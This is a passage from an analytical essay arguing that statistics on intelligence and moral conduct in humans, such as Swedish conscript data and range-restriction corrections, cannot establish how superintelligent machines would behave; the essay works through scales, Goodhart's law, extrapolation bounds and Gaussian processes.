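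tickybob's post tries to measure intelligence by the brain's resources instead of by rank. It calculates that if neuron count explained all differences in intelligence, its SD would have to be 76% of the average. The cleverest of 10 billion people, at about 6.5 SDs, would then have the equivalent of about 6 times as many neurons as the average person. A language model with 6 times as many parameters needs about 36 times as much computation to train. By this estimate, the gap between the average person and the cleverest is smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 in training computation.

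The post calls this a toy model, and its answer depends on the assumption that each SD adds 76% of the average neuron equivalent. Another commenter suggested that the factors behind intelligence might multiply instead. If each SD multiplied the neuron equivalent by 1.76, the cleverest person would have about 39 times the average, or about 1,500 times the computation. The data on human brains and test scores are compatible with both answers.

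### Scales built from question difficulty

Psychologists have a method that doesn't depend on rank, called item response theory. It places people and questions on one scale, so that a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between their ability and its difficulty. In the simplest version,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Machines can answer the same questions and be placed on the same scale, which is roughly how the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compared models with people.

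The numbers are arbitrary, like degrees Celsius. In the single-scale version, the lab set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150 to match an existing index.

ADeLe, a set of 16,108 questions, has more concrete levels. An AI model rated each question from 0 to 5 on 18 dimensions of difficulty, and humans checked a subset of the ratings. On the knowledge scales, level 1 is elementary school knowledge and level 5 is graduate-level knowledge or beyond. A test-taker's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right. This score does not depend on who else takes the test, so it avoids the main weakness of IQ.

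However, ADeLe contains no question rated above 5, and the lab's post *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* reports that at least one model has exceeded 5 on every dimension. A score above 5 is based on how reliably the model answers questions well below its limit. In item response theory, a test-taker who gets everything right has no definite ability estimate, because the formula fits the answers better the higher we assume the ability to be. Harder questions would extend the scale, but somebody has to write them and know the answers.

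Two other scales use human performance as the unit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero and Martínez-Plumed, 2026) proposes defining each level by the share of the world's population who would succeed, with that share shrinking by a constant factor at each step up. If the factor were 10, the scale would end just below level 10, where one person in 8 billion succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks by how long they take skilled professionals. Hours are the most natural unit discussed here because an hour is the same length everywhere on the scale, but they can't measure a task that no human could ever finish.

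### The same people on different scales

Changing the scale can change the shape of a trend without changing anyone's rank. *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark for language models, lists the rating at each percentile of human users on Codeforces, a programming site that rates users by their contest results. We can convert these percentiles into IQ-style scores. From the 1st percentile to the 10th, the IQ-style score rises by about 16 points and the rating by 35. From the 51st to the 84th, the IQ-style score rises by about 15 points and the rating by 374. An outcome that rose steadily with the IQ-style score would therefore climb very steeply at the bottom and much more gently in the middle when plotted against the rating.

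To see how this affects an extrapolation, suppose that each extra SD of intelligence doubles the number of problems a person can solve in an hour, and that good conduct rises by 0.2 SDs for each SD of intelligence, as in the opening illustration. Suppose also that on a fixed test, the average person gets half the questions right and more able people approach 100%.

| Intelligence in SDs | Problems solved per hour | Share of test correct | Average conduct in SDs |
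|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 50% | 0 |
| +1 | 16 | 67% | +0.2 |
| +2 | 32 | 80% | +0.4 |
| +3 | 64 | 89% | +0.6 |
| Machine (+10) | 8,192 | 99.9% | ? |

All three measures of intelligence rank people in the same order. Conduct rises in a straight line when plotted against SDs. The line flattens when plotted against problems per hour, because the first 0.2 increase in conduct took 8 extra problems per hour and the last took 32. It steepens when plotted against the share of the test correct.

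Suppose the trend continues at its current rate from the top human to the machine. If that rate is per SD, the machine's expected conduct is 2 SDs above average. If it is per extra problem solved, the expected conduct is about 51 SDs above average, and if it is per extra percentage point on the test, only about 0.85 SDs. If the scatter around the prediction is the same as among people, the chance that the machine behaves worse than the average person is about 1 in 50 in the first case, practically zero in the second, and about 1 in 5 in the third.

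None of these is the correct answer, because nothing in the example makes one scale more basic than the others. This problem is separate from the fact that many curves can fit the same human data on a single scale. Even if we knew the relationship among humans perfectly, we would not know what it would mean for it to continue in the same way beyond the human range, because any relationship that always rises is a straight line on some scale.

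The claim that cleverer minds behave better on average does hold under every change of scale that preserves their order. But it is weak because it leaves open how much better they behave. It is consistent with a curve that always rises but never gets past 0.7 SDs above average, and at that level about 24% of minds would still behave worse than the average person. Anyone who wants a stronger conclusion has to say on which scale the trend continues and why that scale is right. Until they do, "the trend continues" could mean any of the three predictions above, or many others.

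## What a narrow range does to a correlation

Even if someone settled the question of units and found that people's conduct improves in a straight line with intelligence on the chosen scale, human data would cover only a short stretch of that line. Psychologists who check hiring and admission tests have dealt with a smaller version of this problem since 1903, when the statistician Karl Pearson published the first correction for it. An employer can compare its employees' test scores with their work, but it never sees the work of the applicants it rejected. At face value, the psychologists' corrections support optimism about superintelligence, because they imply that a correlation that is weak in a narrow sample may be strong in a wider population.

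### How selection shrinks a correlation

*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) simulated 5,000 people whose test scores and job performance correlated at 0.60. Among the people in the upper half of test scores, the correlation fell to 0.398. The best-fitting line did not move, so an extra point on the test still went with the same gain in performance.

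The correlation and the slope behave differently because the correlation depends on the relative size of two sources of variation. Some people perform better because they score higher, and some for other reasons, such as effort or luck. Removing the low scorers shrinks the first source but not the second, so test scores account for a smaller share of the remaining differences. The slope doesn't depend on how many high or low scorers the sample contains, as long as the true relationship is a straight line.

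The correlation shrinks further as selection gets harsher. In another of Dunbar and Linn's examples, an employer selects people on a test that correlates at 0.50 with performance in the whole population. Among the top 30% of scorers the correlation is 0.29, and among the top 5% it is 0.21. A second test, which the employer did not use, correlates at only 0.45 in the population but at 0.30 in that top 5%, so the worse test looks better when only the people hired are examined.

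The Swedish conscripts included nearly all the young men in the country, so the correlations found among them would need correcting for range restriction only if they were used to describe a population of minds wider than Swedish men.

### The correction formula

The correction assumes that the line predicting conduct from intelligence, and the scatter around it, are the same in the wide population as in the narrow one. If intelligence and conduct are both measured in the narrow group's SDs, the line's slope is *r* and the variance of conduct around it (the squared SD) is 1 − *r*².

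Now take a wider population whose intelligence is spread *U* times as widely. On the same line, intelligence produces a variance in conduct of *r*²*U*². The other causes still add 1 − *r*², so the SD of conduct in the wide population is √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²). A correlation equals the slope times the spread of intelligence, divided by the spread of conduct. That gives

*R* = *rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²).

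Psychologists call this formula Thorndike's Case 2, after the psychologist who set it out in 1949. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the same formula for a function in the statistics language R. In Dunbar and Linn's simulation, the formula raised the shrunken correlation from 0.398 to 0.577, close to the true 0.60.

The table applies the formula to *r* = 0.15, the correlation between test scores and self-rated altruism in the Swedish survey.

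| Spread of intelligence compared with people's (*U*) | Corrected correlation (*R*) | Share of variation in conduct that intelligence accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (people only) | 0.15 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.998 | 99.6% |

The optimist therefore has a good reply to the objection that the human correlation is too small to matter. If the relationship is linear, we would expect a correlation of 0.15 among people even if intelligence accounted for nearly all the differences in conduct among minds in general. For a mind 20 SDs above the human average in intelligence, the predicted conduct is 3 SDs above average, and the chance that it would behave worse than the average person is about 0.1%, or 1 in 830.

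However, the formula adds no evidence to the human data. The prediction for the mind at 20 SDs comes straight from the human slope and scatter, so we can calculate it without choosing a value for *U*. The corrected correlation expresses the same slope relative to a much larger variation. Part of that variation comes from minds far below us. The same line predicts that a mind 20 SDs below average would behave 3 SDs worse than the average person, and it's hard to say what that would mean for an insect, for example.

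The formula also magnifies errors. The usual margin of error on the survey's correlation is about 0.08 either way. At the low end, 0.07, the mind at 20 SDs has about a 1 in 12 chance of behaving worse than the average person. At the high end, 0.23, the chance is about 1 in 900,000. The formula enlarges negative correlations too. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta's figure of −0.06 for IQ and hours of volunteering, which could easily be due to chance, becomes −0.52 at *U* = 10.

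Dunbar and Linn report how much precision is lost in ordinary test studies. For a sample of 100 people and a corrected correlation of 0.5, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 0.075 with no restriction and 0.198 at *U* = 3. A researcher would need data on about 328 more people to make up for this loss. Dunbar and Linn's table stops at *U* = 3, but the argument about superintelligence requires much larger values.

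### When the correction fails

The derivation assumed a straight-line relationship with constant scatter. It also assumed that the narrow group differs from everyone else only because someone selected it on the test score. Le and Schmidt (2006) state this last condition and call Case 2 by far the most widely used correction.

Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested what happens when these conditions fail. They used the test scores of 913 schoolchildren to build six data sets, none of which had both a straight-line relationship and constant scatter. They then simulated selecting between 20% and 90% of the children under five selection rules, and compared the corrected correlation with the true one, which they knew because they had everyone's scores.

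When the selection rule used something besides the test score, the errors were reasonably small only for mild selection. The corrected correlation was within 21% of the true value when 80% of the children were selected, but as much as 37% off when 70% were. Where the line flattened among high scorers, the formula underestimated the correlation but still came closer than no correction. In one data set, where the line steepened and the scatter shrank among high scorers, the formula overestimated the correlation so much that the uncorrected figure was nearly always closer to the truth. Gross and Fleischman concluded that the formula "is not robust" and that whether to use it depends on prior knowledge of the shape of the relationship.

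Their paper also gives a simple rule for the direction of the error. It compares the best-fitting line in the narrow group with the best-fitting line in the full population:

*W* = (narrow slope ÷ full slope) × (full scatter ÷ narrow scatter).

The corrected correlation is exact when *W* is 1, too low when *W* is below 1 and too high when it is above 1. *W* is always 1 if the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter and selection depends only on the test score. But Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the formula can also hold for curved relationships with uneven scatter, because the effects of the curve and the uneven scatter can cancel.

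Dunbar and Linn review several other tests. One used seven Navy technical schools where researchers had results for every student who finished the course, so they could hide some and try to recover the full correlation. The corrected values were generally closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones, but overcorrections were common. In simulations from 1982, the corrections were more often too small, especially when the slope was shallower at the extremes. So the correction often improves estimates in hiring research, where the wide population is typically at most two or three times as varied as the narrow one.

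In the worrying cases for superhuman minds, *W* is above 1. If conduct improves more slowly beyond the human range than within it, the full slope is smaller than the human slope. If minds outside the human range vary more in their conduct than people of equal intelligence, the full scatter is larger than the human scatter. Suppose the slope stays at 0.15 everywhere but the scatter among minds in general is five times as large as among people. The true correlation at *U* = 10 is then 0.29 instead of 0.83. A mind at 20 SDs still has an expected conduct 3 SDs above average, but its chance of behaving worse than the average person rises from 0.1% to about 27%.

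Larger scatter among machines is plausible, because designers could give them a far wider variety of goals than people have. This doesn't establish that the scatter is five times as large, or even larger at all. No study of people can measure the scatter among machines, and the 0.1% figure depends on it completely.

The selection condition is also a problem, because evolution, bodies and upbringing set people apart from other possible minds in many ways at once, not only in intelligence. In Dunbar and Linn's simulations, selecting on another quality that correlated at 0.90 with the test changed the slope as well as the correlation, and Case 2 estimated the correlation at 0.54 when the true value was 0.60. An underestimate like this would support the optimist's case, but it occurred where all the qualities involved correlated positively with one another. Among minds in general, we don't know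 how the features that people share relate to either intelligence or conduct, so the human slope could be too steep or too shallow.

### The dispute over job performance

Researchers disagree about this correction even for humans. For many years, the best-known estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review. It was corrected for errors in measuring performance and for range restriction. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2021), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that the range-restriction correction was often far too large, and they revised the estimate to 0.31.

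Their argument concerns predictive and concurrent studies. In a predictive study, researchers test job applicants and then look at how those hired perform. If the employer hired the top half on the test alone, the SD of scores among those hired is 0.60 times the applicants' SD, so *U* is 1.67. In a concurrent study, researchers test people who already have the job, usually hired on some other basis, such as an interview. This basis rarely correlates above 0.50 with the test. At a correlation of 0.50, the SD of test scores shrinks by at most 10%, unless the employer hired fewer than about one applicant in ten.

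Normally, only predictive studies supply the data for calculating *U*, but about 80% of the studies in these reviews are concurrent. Reviewers took the large *U* from the few studies that reported one and applied it to the rest. Sackett and colleagues recommended making no correction where researchers lack a sound basis for estimating the restriction.

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected to the advice against correcting concurrent studies for range restriction and described conditions under which restriction could be substantial. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they endorse correction when the necessary information exists, and that they consider Oh and colleagues' conditions uncommon.

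Other critics made the stronger point that the restriction had been measured. Most of the data behind the 0.31 came from a US government testing programme whose manual lists the spread of scores in every sample. Those spreads were well below that of the working population, by about a third on one estimate, so the critics thought it odd to assume there was no restriction. Sackett's side had called the one-third estimate implausible, because nothing about how those workers got their jobs seemed able to produce so much restriction.

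The disagreement may come partly from the choice of wide population. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, traced overprediction to comparing workers with national norms instead of recent local applicants, the people an employer chooses among. The argument continued in September 2025, when Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, a group that included several of the critics, published again on ability testing and job performance.

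Only part of the decline in the estimate comes from the correction. In studies from this century, the corrected figure is about 0.23. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, which combined 153 samples totaling 40,740 people, found an average correlation of 0.16 before any correction. Sackett and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that modern jobs depend more on teamwork and less on manufacturing tasks.

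Both sides accept the formula. Sackett and colleagues say so directly, and dispute the values of *U* that people put into it. Experts on hiring have argued for years over whether *U* is nearer 1 or 1.5, even though the workers in question exist and could take the same test. For minds in general, nobody has a sample for estimating *U*, and it isn't clear whether the wide population should be all possible minds or the ones that people are likely to build. Anyone who says that intelligence and morality correlate at 0.83, or at any other figure, among minds in general has chosen a population without measuring it. This objection doesn't apply to the forecast for one particular mind, which needs only the slope and the scatter.

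### Why the most intelligent are rarely the most moral

When two traits are positively correlated, the person who ranks highest on one may not rank highest on the other. The blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* gives the example of arm strength and grip strength, which correlate strongly. The person with the strongest arm has a very strong grip, but a couple of other people in the data have stronger grips.

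*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) explains the effect with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. More intelligence always makes a person richer, yet the smartest person is unlikely to be the richest. The smartest person is probably not exceptionally conscientious, but someone among the many slightly less intelligent people probably is, and that person ends up richer.

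With a correlation of 0.15, people's rankings in intelligence and morality would be only weakly related. In a group of 1,000 people, the most intelligent would on average be about 3.2 SDs above the mean, an IQ of about 149. That person's expected morality would be only about 0.5 SDs above average, and about 360 of the others would be more moral. The chance that the most intelligent person was also the most moral would be about 1 in 250, compared with 1 in 1,000 if intelligence and morality were unrelated. The most moral person would have an expected IQ of about 107.

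The most intelligent person is still likely to be morally better than average, so this doesn't refute the optimist. It does refute the stronger claim, which people may come to assume, that the most intelligent mind would be the best or close to it. If the correlation among minds were 0.998, the most intelligent would rank very near the top in morality, but that figure holds only if the relationship is linear and the scatter is constant.

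### Heavy-tailed errors

The calculations so far have assumed that deviations from the line follow a bell curve. Extreme deviations are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose that conduct still rises by 0.15 SDs per SD of intelligence and the scatter has the same SD, but it follows a standard heavy-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom). The chance that the mind at 20 SDs behaves worse than the average person then rises from 1 in 830 to about 1 in 150. The chance that it behaves worse than someone 3 SDs below average, whose conduct is worse than that of about 99.9% of people, rises from less than 1 in a billion to about 1 in 1,100. For a very powerful mind, the chance of such extremely bad conduct matters most, and we cannot estimate it from the line alone.

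Heavy tails can also change the average trend between a measure and its goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, models a measure as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy, and examines the correlation between measure and goal among the highest values of the measure. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the correlation goes to zero, but very slowly. If it follows a power law, a kind of heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation can turn negative.

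A correlation that vanishes at the top of the range isn't necessarily bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when the goal and the discrepancy between measure and goal both follow bell curves, the expected value of the goal rises without limit even as the correlation disappears. It also studies a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy, where the expected value of the goal falls to zero, the lowest value it can take in that model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the harmful case as one in which pushing the measure higher makes the goal worse.

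To apply this to minds, we can treat intelligence as the measure and moral conduct as the goal. We can then write a mind's intelligence as 0.15 times its morality plus everything else that affects intelligence. Any two correlated quantities can be written this way, so this doesn't mean that morality causes intelligence. Among people, "everything else" follows a bell curve with an SD of about 1, and a person 20 SDs above the mean in intelligence would have an expected morality 3 SDs above the mean.

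Now suppose that a few minds get their intelligence mainly from another source, such as computing power, which is unrelated to morality and has an SD of 10. These minds give the whole population a heavy tail, and a mind at 20 SDs is almost certainly one of them, because the human sources practically never produce such a score. Its expected morality is 0.03 SDs above average, and it has about a 49% chance of behaving worse than the average person.

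In both versions of the example, the correlation among people is 0.15 and a study of people would find the same straight line. The human data also can't rule out heavy tails in intelligence, because test makers convert scores to a bell curve. Someone who expects the 3 SD forecast to hold has to argue that whatever makes machines intelligent is linked to good conduct in the same way as whatever makes people intelligent.

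## Why data inside the range cannot fix the curve outside it

The forecast of 3 SDs for a mind at +20 assumes that the line stays straight for 17 SDs past the top of the human range. Even if everyone agreed on a scale of intelligence, and machines became intelligent for the same reasons as people, the forecast would still depend on the functional form, which studies of people can't settle. Those studies can measure the curve's height and slope near the human average very precisely, but many curves share that height and slope there and differ widely at +20.

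### Why a short stretch of a curve looks straight

A short enough piece of any smooth curve looks like a straight line, just as the Earth looks flat from the ground. Near the human average, we can write the average conduct of minds at *x* SDs as

conduct = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² + *dx*³ + …

Here *a* is the height of the curve at the average, *b* is its slope there, and *c*, *d* and the rest describe how it bends. As *x* goes from +2 to +20, *bx* grows by a factor of 10, *cx*² by 100 and *dx*³ by 1,000. A bend too small to notice among people can therefore outweigh the slope for a superintelligence.

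At the human average, all three curves in the table have a slope of 0.15, the figure from the Swedish altruism survey. The first is the straight line 0.15*x*. The second is tanh(0.15*x*), which starts out straight and levels off at 1. The third is the parabola 0.15*x* − 0.0075*x*², which peaks at +10 and then falls. There are arguments for each shape, but the question here is only whether we could tell them apart using human data.

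| Intelligence in SDs | Line | Levelling curve | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.33 |
| +2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| +3 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| +10 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| +20 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Chance that a mind at +20 behaves worse than the average person | 0.1% | 16% | 50% |

Within the human range, the curves are never more than 0.1 SDs apart, while individuals' conduct varies around them with an SD of about 1. At +20, the curves are up to 3 SDs apart. An optimist can make the same kind of argument by flipping the sign of the parabola's bend, which gives a curve that reaches 0.33 at +2 and 6 at +20.

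The Swedish figures on giving have the same problem. Elinder and Erixson found an average rate of 17%. To extend the trend from there, we could, for each SD, add 7.1 percentage points, multiply the rate by 1.4, or multiply the odds of giving by about 1.6. For the men in the top band, who averaged about +2.1 SDs, each method produces a rate of roughly a third, which is about the rate in the registers.

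At +20, adding points implies that 159% of minds would give, and multiplying the rate implies about 14,000%. Both are impossible, so both trends must break down before then. Adding points passes 100% near +12, and multiplying the rate passes it just after +5. The odds method gives 99.96%, but it stays below 100% only because odds have no upper limit, and it contains no more information about machines than the other two methods.

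### How many people it would take to see the bend

A large enough study could detect the parabola's bend. Researchers would fit a curve with an *x*² term and test whether its coefficient, *c*, differs from zero. If test scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of *c* is σ/√(2*n*), where σ is the scatter around the curve and *n* is the number of people. By convention, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting a significant result, the true value has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With a bend of 0.0075 and a scatter of about 1, this gives

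*n* = 2.8² / (2 × 0.0075²) ≈ 70,000 people.

The altruism survey, with 581 people, would detect the bend about 6% of the time, barely more than its 5% false-positive rate. The bend would raise R² by only 0.0001, about a tenth of the average gain that Brown and colleagues treated as negligible. The levelling curve is even harder to distinguish from a line, because it bends down above the average and up below it. Detecting it would take about 1.2 million people, nearly as many as in the Swedish register study.

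The next table shows how precisely studies of different sizes could measure the bend, and how uncertain that would leave a forecast at +20, where any error in *c* is multiplied by 400. It assumes perfect measurements of conduct on a continuous scale, which no register provides.

| People tested | Margin of error on the bend | Margin of error on the forecast at +20 |
|---|---|---|
| 581 | ±0.057 | ±23 SDs |
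| 70,000 | ±0.005 | ±2.1 SDs |
| 1.27 million | ±0.0012 | ±0.5 SDs |
| 8 billion | ±0.000015 | ±0.006 SDs |

The apparent near-certainty in the last row holds only if the true curve is a parabola. A different curve could follow the straight line exactly up to +5 and then fall below it by 0.02 × (*x* − 5)². That curve peaks near +9 and drops to −1.5 at +20, where a mind would have about a 94% chance of behaving worse than the average person.

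No sample of people could reveal this late bend. If ability follows a bell curve that far out, we would expect fewer than one man above +5 in the Swedish registers and about 2,300 people above +5 in the whole world. Nearly all of them would be only just above +5, so their conduct would differ from the straight line by about 0.001 SDs on average. The standard error for the average of 2,300 people is 0.02 SDs, about 15 times as large. If the bend began at +7, probably nobody alive would be past it.

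The parabola and the late bend correspond to two problems that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In "model insufficiency", people fit a simple curve because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and the fit fails where those terms matter more. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Their example is wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. More data from the observed region can fix model insufficiency, but not a change in regime.

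### Measuring how far a question is from the data

Political scientists face this problem when they ask what would happen if a country changed its form of government. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved that answers to such questions can depend more on the choice of model the farther the question is from the data. They consider two models that agree at the centre of the data and assume that each has a maximum slope, *L*₁ and *L*₂. At a distance *d* from the centre, the gap between the models can be as large as

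(*L*₁ + *L*₂) × *d*.

The gap is largest when one model rises as fast as it can and the other falls as fast as it can. Suppose conduct changes by at most 0.15 SDs, in either direction, for each SD of intelligence. Two models that agree up to +3 SDs of intelligence could then be 5.1 SDs apart at +20, with one predicting conduct at +3.0 and the other at −2.1. The proof gives the largest possible gap and doesn't estimate the likely one.

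Confidence intervals don't protect against this. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, fit a line and a quadratic curve to simulated data in which the explanatory variable runs from 1 to 2. The two fits are almost indistinguishable in that range, but much farther out the quadratic curve leaves the line's confidence interval. The interval allows for chance errors in the line's slope and height, but not for the possibility that the relationship isn't a line. In another of their examples, a model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's income implies that 50 extra years would add $50,000.

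King and Zeng offer two checks, neither of which needs a model, for when a question is too far from the data. One tests whether the question lies outside the data. With a single variable, this means above the highest observation or below the lowest. With two variables, we can picture each observation as a nail in a board, with a rubber band stretched around all the nails. Any question outside the band requires extrapolation, and the same idea works with more variables.

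The other check divides distance by the range of the data. If the human range is 6 SDs wide, a machine at +20 is 2.8 ranges from a person at +3 and 3.3 from the average person. King and Zeng's rule of thumb is to take roughly the average distance between two observations and count how many observations are that close to the point in question. For intelligence, that distance is about 1.1 SDs. About 74% of people are that close to the average person, 19% to a person at +2, 3% to a person at +3, and none to a machine at +20.

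A machine of ordinary intelligence can also fall outside the range of the data. A machine at +1 is well inside the human range of intelligence. But suppose we add a second variable, whether human parents raised the mind, and human parents raised everyone in the data. The data points would then all lie on one straight line, and a machine that nobody raised would be off that line, however average its intelligence.

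King and Zeng applied the checks to a standard data set on democracy, with 5,814 observations that each cover one country in one year. They asked what would have happened if every autocracy had been a full democracy and vice versa. Only 28.4% of these imagined cases were inside the data. Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because the records include autocracies similar to Poland, but Canada becoming one in 1996 was outside. They also re-examined an influential study of 124 civil wars and concluded that its main finding about UN peacekeeping depended mostly on the choice of model.

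Sambanis, one of the researchers behind the peacekeeping study, and Michaelides later proposed other measures of distance, which rest on assumptions that observational data can't test. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, conceded that if those assumptions are correct, their own checks may be too conservative. This gives the optimist the strongest case for extrapolating, since someone who knows the true shape of a curve can extend it far beyond the data, as astronomers do when they predict eclipses. But here that knowledge has to come from a theory of minds, because more human data of the same kind can't supply it.

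An assumption weaker than a full theory can still give a range of answers. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) calculates upper and lower bounds on values outside the data, given an assumption about how the curve behaves there. For example, we could assume that the slope outside the human range stays between the smallest and largest slopes found inside it. If the true curve were the parabola, its slope would fall from 0.195 at −3 to 0.105 at +3, and the bounds at +20 would be about 2.2 and 3.7. These bounds follow correctly from the assumption, but the parabola's actual value at +20 is 0 because the assumption is false for that curve.

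### What evidence can do to prior beliefs

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for how evidence should change someone's confidence in two rival curves:

odds after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data on curve A ÷ probability of the data on curve B).

If both curves make the data equally probable, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the choice were between the line and the parabola, data from 581 people would typically favour the true curve by a factor of only about 1.05, which would leave somebody who began undecided about 51% confident in it. With 70,000 people, the factor would be about 400. For the line against the late bend, the factor is 1 in any sample with nobody above +5.

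Suppose one person gives the line a 90% chance and the late bend 10%, and another gives the line 10% and the late bend 90%. Both could read every published study of human conduct and still disagree by exactly as much. For a mind at +20, the first should put the chance of worse-than-average conduct at about 9%, and the second at about 84%.

Even the first person's estimate is much higher than the 0.1% that the straight line implies, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% probability given to the late bend. Someone 99% confident in the line should still estimate the chance at about 1%, almost nine times the line's figure. The line's figure of 1 in 830 is therefore right only for someone practically certain that the trend never bends, and no human data could justify that certainty.

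Favoring a straight line, as the simplest curve, until something contradicts it is a sensible rule within the range of the data. But it doesn't help us choose among the three ways of extending the Swedish giving trend, because each is a straight line on some scale (percentage points, the logarithm of the rate, or the logarithm of the odds).

Finding no bend among people is some evidence that the curve never bends. Suppose someone thinks the curve is as likely to bend once as not at all, and that the bend is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and +20 SDs. The human range, −3 to +3, covers 6 of those 23 SDs. If a study that could detect any bend in the human range found none, the probability of a bend would fall from 50% to 42.5%, and any bend would have to be beyond +3.

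### Spreading belief over all smooth curves

Four hand-picked curves leave out most of the possibilities. A Gaussian process spreads belief over every smooth curve. Before seeing any data, we assign a bell curve of possible values to the curve's height at each level of intelligence. We then choose a rule for how strongly the heights at any two levels are correlated. The heights at +2 and +2.1 should be nearly identical, but the heights at +2 and +20 might be almost unrelated. When we learn the height at one level from data, our forecast at another level shifts by an amount that depends on this correlation.

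*Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the most commonly used rule, the squared exponential:

correlation = exp(−*d*² / (2*ℓ*²)).

Here *d* is the distance between the two levels and *ℓ* is the length scale, which sets how quickly the curve can change. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) explains the length scale by how often a typical curve rises through a given value. A curve rises through its average value about once every 2π*ℓ*. With a length scale of 5 SDs, that is once every 31 SDs, so the whole human range would cover about a fifth of one cycle.

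The levels +2 and +20 are 18 SDs apart. If the length scale is 5, the correlation between the curve's heights at those two levels is about 0.0015, so human data give practically no information about the machine. If it is 20, the correlation is 0.67.

Human data also give us the slope. If we know that the curve has a height of 0 and a slope of 0.15 at the human average, the forecast at *x* is the straight line's value multiplied by exp(−*x*² / (2*ℓ*²)). This assumes, as is common, that the curve's expected height before any data is zero. For the last column of the table, we set the spread of possible heights so that a slope of 0.15 would be unsurprising.

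| Length scale in SDs | Correlation between heights at +2 and +20 | Forecast at +3 | Forecast at +20 | Typical error of forecast at +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

All three length scales give similar forecasts for the cleverest people. At +20, the longest one almost reproduces the straight line, and the shortest gives zero. *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021), a paper that uses Gaussian processes in cosmology, describes how predictions far from the data stop depending on them and return to whatever value and uncertainty the researcher started with. Here the starting value was zero by convention, so the forecast of zero is not evidence that the machine would behave like an average person.

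Human data can help choose the length scale, which is the only feature of the correlation rule that can be learned from data, according to *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation* (2013). A curve with a length scale of 5 would typically bend about three times as sharply at the human average as the parabola does, and a study of tens of thousands of people should detect this. So a large study might well provide evidence for a length scale of 20 or 100 over one of 5.

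However, the squared exponential rule depends only on the distance between two levels, so when we use it at +20, we assume that the curve is as smooth there as it is among people. The late bend violates this assumption, as would any other change in regime. An optimist who adopts a long length scale is making a claim about minds in general, but the human data support it only within the human range.

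### What the human data rule out

Human data do rule out some curves. The top band of Swedish conscripts gives at more than twice the rate of the middle band, but the two rates would be about the same if giving peaked at +1 and then fell as steeply as it had risen. A straight line in percentage points also fits poorly, since it implies that about 2% of the lowest band give, when about 6% do. The altruism survey is too small to be as useful. Even if it had found a perfectly straight trend, its margin of error would allow a peak as low as +1.3.

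Findings on crime are less consistent about the shape. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, which followed Finnish men, found a mostly linear link between IQ and offending that curved somewhat among the very lowest and very highest scorers. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, used a large American survey and found less offending at both low and high IQs than in between. They caution that differences in social class may limit what statistical adjustments can do. Neither study suggests a surge of crime among the most intelligent people, so both are evidence against a curve that turns sharply for the worse inside the range. But if researchers can disagree about the shape where they have thousands of people to study, they have little basis for choosing one at +20.

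Human data also constrain the curve a short way beyond the range. If average conduct at +3 is 0.45 SDs above the human average, and again never changes by more than 0.15 SDs per SD of intelligence, then it can't fall below the human average before +6. At +5 it must be between 0.15 and 0.75 SDs above it. So on these assumptions, the human trend is a reasonable guide to the average conduct of minds slightly more intelligent than the cleverest people, if they resemble people in other ways.

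## The case that the trend continues or strengthens

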